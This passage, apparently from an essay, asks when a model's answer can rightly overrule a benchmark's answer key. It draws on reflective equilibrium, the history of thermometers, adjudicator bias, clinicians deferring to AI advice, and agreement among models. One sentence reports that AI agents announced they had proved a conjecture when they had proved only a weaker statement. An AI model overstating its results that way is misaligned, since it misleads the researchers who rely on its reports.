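However, weak labels often belong to harder questions. Suppose a model is 98% accurate on yes-or-no questions with firm labels, and 10% of the weak labels are wrong. If the model is just as accurate on the weakly labeled questions, and its errors are independent of the label errors, it has an 84% chance of being right when it disagrees with a weak label. If its accuracy on those questions is only 85%, the chance falls to 39%. The particularist therefore needs to test the model on some hard cases that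 later evidence settled, such as the mammograms of women who developed cancer within three years.

A methodist would choose the deciding procedure before anyone knows whether it will favor the model or the label. A proof checker, a legal text or a patient's later health can settle a dispute without anyone trusting either one. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) gives an example from EU law. The published text of a regulation on plastics that touch food did not make a certain test mandatory, but an official correction did. The corrected text is the law, so it settles the question however many annotators or models disagree.

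On most questions, an authority's answer isn't true just because the authority gave it, so someone has to decide whether the method of answering suits the question. People usually do this by trying the method on cases they already understand. If a follow-up period were so short that slow-growing cancers were counted as false alarms, doctors would lengthen it. They would be using cases to correct the method, as a particularist does.

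### Revising cases and rules together

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that people justify rules of inference and particular inferences by bringing them into agreement with each other. They change a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they won't change. John Rawls later applied this approach to ethics and named it reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as working back and forth between judgments about particular cases and the principles behind them.

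Neither the model nor the human labels automatically take precedence. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person can revise less firmly held judgments to fit a well-confirmed part of a theory, deciding case by case what is most likely to be true. The annotators who relabeled ImageNet in 2026 worked in much the same way, sometimes changing a picture's label and sometimes the definition of its class.

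This is a better description of how careful people correct a benchmark than either pure view. The main objection is that beliefs can fit together and still be false. If the labels, instructions and model answers all contain the same confusion between two snakes, revising them to agree may only make the confusion harder to find. Rawls tried to guard against settling too early by requiring people to consider rival theories and the arguments for them. For a benchmark, the equivalent is to consider evidence that neither the annotators nor the models produced, such as where the snake was photographed.

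### How thermometers came to correct the senses

The history of temperature shows how a source can come to correct the cases that earned it trust. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how people first accepted thermometers because they rose when things felt hotter, and later let them overrule sensation. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in ice water and cool to a hand that has been in hot water. A thermometer gives the same reading wherever each hand goes in, so people trust it over their hands. They can still trust sensation in plain cases, such as when ice feels colder than boiling water.

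Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers disagree even when each is marked at the freezing and boiling points of water and its scale is divided evenly. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of notes on Chang's book, reports that when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26. Nobody could look up the true temperature to see which was right, and sensation was too coarse to settle the dispute.

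The nineteenth-century physicist Victor Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of one another. This agreement was a reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove them right. Benchmarks allow similar tests. ImageNet gives some identical pictures different labels, which is evidence against its labeling process even if nobody knows what the pictures show.

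Regnault's test was informative because he varied things that might cause errors, such as the glass. Agreement among models trained on the same web pages is weaker evidence, because the pages are a likely cause of error and the comparison doesn't vary them.

### Who checks the adjudicator?

A skeptic could object that adjudicators' judgments need checking too, and adjudicators do have habits that can decide disputes. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, adjudicators chose "hallucination", meaning an unsupported statement, in 83% of the conflicts on one dataset and 73% on another, and tended to choose it at any sign of inconsistency. They would often side with a model that had the same tendency, even if the tendency were a mistake. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, notes that researchers often treat adjudication as final and do it only once, so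 it had two adjudicators review some of the same passages.

A second adjudicator can reveal disagreement but can't guarantee that either adjudicator is right, so the skeptic is correct that the regress has no natural end. But the same argument applies to the original label, since the people who wrote it also needed a criterion, so it gives us no reason to prefer the label to the model. At most it supports leaving the answer open, as HLE-Verified did for 689 items. Researchers can also test adjudicators on cases whose answers they know, as Amazon's team did, and a skeptic who doubts even those cases can't rely on any benchmark.

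### A false label or a poor labeling process

A defeater is a reason to give up a belief. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds, now usually called rebutting and undercutting. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the belief's support is unreliable, though the belief may still be true.

An ImageNet photo of a snake labeled "Saharan horned viper" was taken in Utah, which is evidence that the label is false. If we had learned only that the worker who approved the label couldn't tell that species from a similar one, we would have lost our reason to believe the label, but it could still be correct.

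Evidence about how a label was produced can change the odds that a model is right to dispute it. On yes-or-no questions, assuming independent errors, a model with 90% accuracy has a 32% chance of being right when it disputes a label from a process that is right 95% of the time. If we learn that the label came from an annotator who is right only 60% of the time, the chance rises to 86%, even though we have learned nothing new about the question itself. The discovery also casts doubt on the annotator's other labels, including those that the model matched, so we may have to recalculate the model's 90% accuracy.

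People sometimes mistake a reason to doubt a label for evidence that the label is wrong. Amazon's team did this on SciFact when it counted its checker as right about 12 labels only because those labels lacked support. To show that the checker was right, the team also needed evidence for the checker's answers.

### A reason that others can check

In the cases so far, people have challenged a label because of an argument that it was wrong, a discovery about where it came from, a model's record of success in past disputes, or just the model's confidence or agreement with other models. An argument is the best of these reasons, because anyone who can follow it no longer has to rely on the model's record.

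*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) describes an MMLU question that asks which of four things is a biotic factor that could affect a population's growth. The labeled answer is the destruction of the ozone layer. "Biotic" means having to do with living things, and another option is a sudden reduction in animals available as food. A reader who knows the word can correct the label immediately, even if a very bad model pointed out the mistake.

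Harder arguments need more care. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs and most of the text for *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), a number theory paper whose human author directed the work. The paper identifies which results don't depend on trusting the AI, such as the agreement between its main list and data that other people computed. The author also points out that one comparison checks only whether the paper extracted figures correctly from published tables, which could themselves be wrong.

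Even when others *can* check an argument, they may miss a mistake in it. In *On The Manin Constant*, Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) proved a conjecture in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years, using a proof found by AI agents. The agents first announced success after proving only a weaker statement, but the authors noticed the gap. Chi later ran 12 independent checks with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and none reported a mistake. But *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for finding errors in proofs, found a mistake that people and the 12 AI checks had missed in an earlier version of the paper.

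The same tool found a significant mistake in each of 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after revision. A mathematician can inspect the step that a reported mistake identifies, but a clean report identifies no such step, and 12 clean reports from related models may all miss the same mistake. A model that disputes a label should therefore identify exactly where the argument for the label fails.

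### When experts believe a bad argument

Experts might also accept an argument because it sounds good. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites its sources. The physicians judged whether any cited source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

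The disputes in which either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, show when they changed their minds.

| | Physician thought a source supported CORA | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought a source supported CORA, they switched to its answer in 77% of the cases where it was right, and gave up a correct answer in 65% (15 of 23) of the cases where it was wrong. A physician's switch was therefore almost no evidence about who was right. An adjudicator who behaves this way will approve good and bad overrides at nearly the same rate.

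Yet the physicians would have been right more often if they had always deferred to CORA, which was right in 171 of these 219 disputes. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 141. The study also doesn't show that the citations caused the switches, since a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it. "Right" here means matching the label of an existing medical benchmark, so if a few of the 23 labels in the smaller group were wrong, some of the harmful switches were corrections.

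Explanations don't always make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, about 30% of radiologists in each of the first two advice groups gave the model's diagnosis. With the ranked list, 80% gave the model's wrong first choice. The comparison is rough because there were only 20 cases and the model didn't always get the same ones wrong in each format.

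Experts can also defer to a system that gives no argument for its verdicts, after seeing as few as 10 correct answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

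These results support having adjudicators answer first and hiding which argument came from a model. Researchers could also include persuasive arguments for answers they know to be false and count how often adjudicators accept them.

### An explanation of how the label went wrong

If someone can show how a mistake got into the answer key, we can reject the label without trusting the model. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces one such mistake through JudgeBench, a benchmark in which models pick the better of two responses. One item comes from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the problem was originally part of a set of calculus questions. The correct answer to the original problem is 209.1 meters, but MMLU-Pro had a wrong label and JudgeBench inherited it.

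The two responses in JudgeBench give 198.7 and 202.7 meters, so neither is right. Knowing where the label went wrong gives us reason to reject it, but a model that preferred the other response would deserve no credit either. The label's history also shows where to look for related errors, in this case among the other items JudgeBench took from MMLU-Pro.

People have to check such a history against the sources, since a model could invent a plausible one for any label. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) flagged statistics exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly and compared them with the original exam materials. It confirmed two wrong answers in the key. Other flagged questions were hard, or needed a picture or another question that the models didn't have.

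### A record of winning blind disputes

A record of blind adjudications is better evidence for an override than a model's score, which shows only how often the model agrees with the labels. The adjudications show how often it is right when it disagrees, without assuming that the disputed labels are true. In disputes over word senses, for instance, the lexicographers sided with GPT-5.5 about twice as often as with the old label.

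The model's past disputes with the labels must resemble the new one, and there must be enough of them. A model that was right in 45 of 50 randomly chosen disputes was probably right in 79% to 96% of all disputes of that kind. That record would justify provisionally replacing labels in bulk when another expert review would cost too much, though several of every hundred replacements would still be wrong.

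Such a record goes out of date as people correct the key. In the earlier example, the model with 98% accuracy was right in 72% of its disputes. Once adjudicators have corrected the 49 labels it correctly disputed, it is wrong in all 19 remaining disputes. Someone who still relied on the 72% figure and overrode the corrected key would add 19 errors.

### Confidence and agreement among models

A model's stated confidence is evidence only if people have checked how often the model is right at that level. Agreement among models looks more promising. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the label. The label was wrong in all 63 cases that reviewers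 could resolve, and the models' answer was right in 61 of them.

Replacing the 69 labels with the models' answers would have given the right answer 88% of the time, even if the models were wrong on all six unresolved questions. The earlier expert recheck of MMLU had found 34 of the 63 errors, so the result doesn't rest only on Yue and Vance's judgment. But the models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the 85 labels that the recheck had corrected, so relying on unanimity would have missed the other 51.

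Agreement was much less reliable elsewhere. In the medical audit, at least eight of the twelve models gave the same answer to 94 of the questions that all of them had missed. The model reviewers rejected the label in 59 of those cases, and the second reviewer's answer matched the models' in only 45. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models missed the same question about a picture, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the pairing of items. Some of those shared answers may be correct answers to mislabeled questions, but the models clearly don't err independently.

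The study of EU law and other corrected texts shows how models can all give the same wrong answer. Researchers asked five models 59 questions whose answers had changed with an official correction. All five gave the corrected answer to six questions and the outdated answer to three, including the question about plastics that touch food. All five had probably been trained on the outdated text. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

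These questions are an unusually hard test because the researchers chose passages with a published error. For most wrong MMLU labels, by contrast, the right answer is probably in many textbooks. Yue and Vance could show that unanimous answers were reliable on MMLU only because people had checked the disputes. That result doesn't apply to corrected laws, where three of the nine unanimous answers were wrong.
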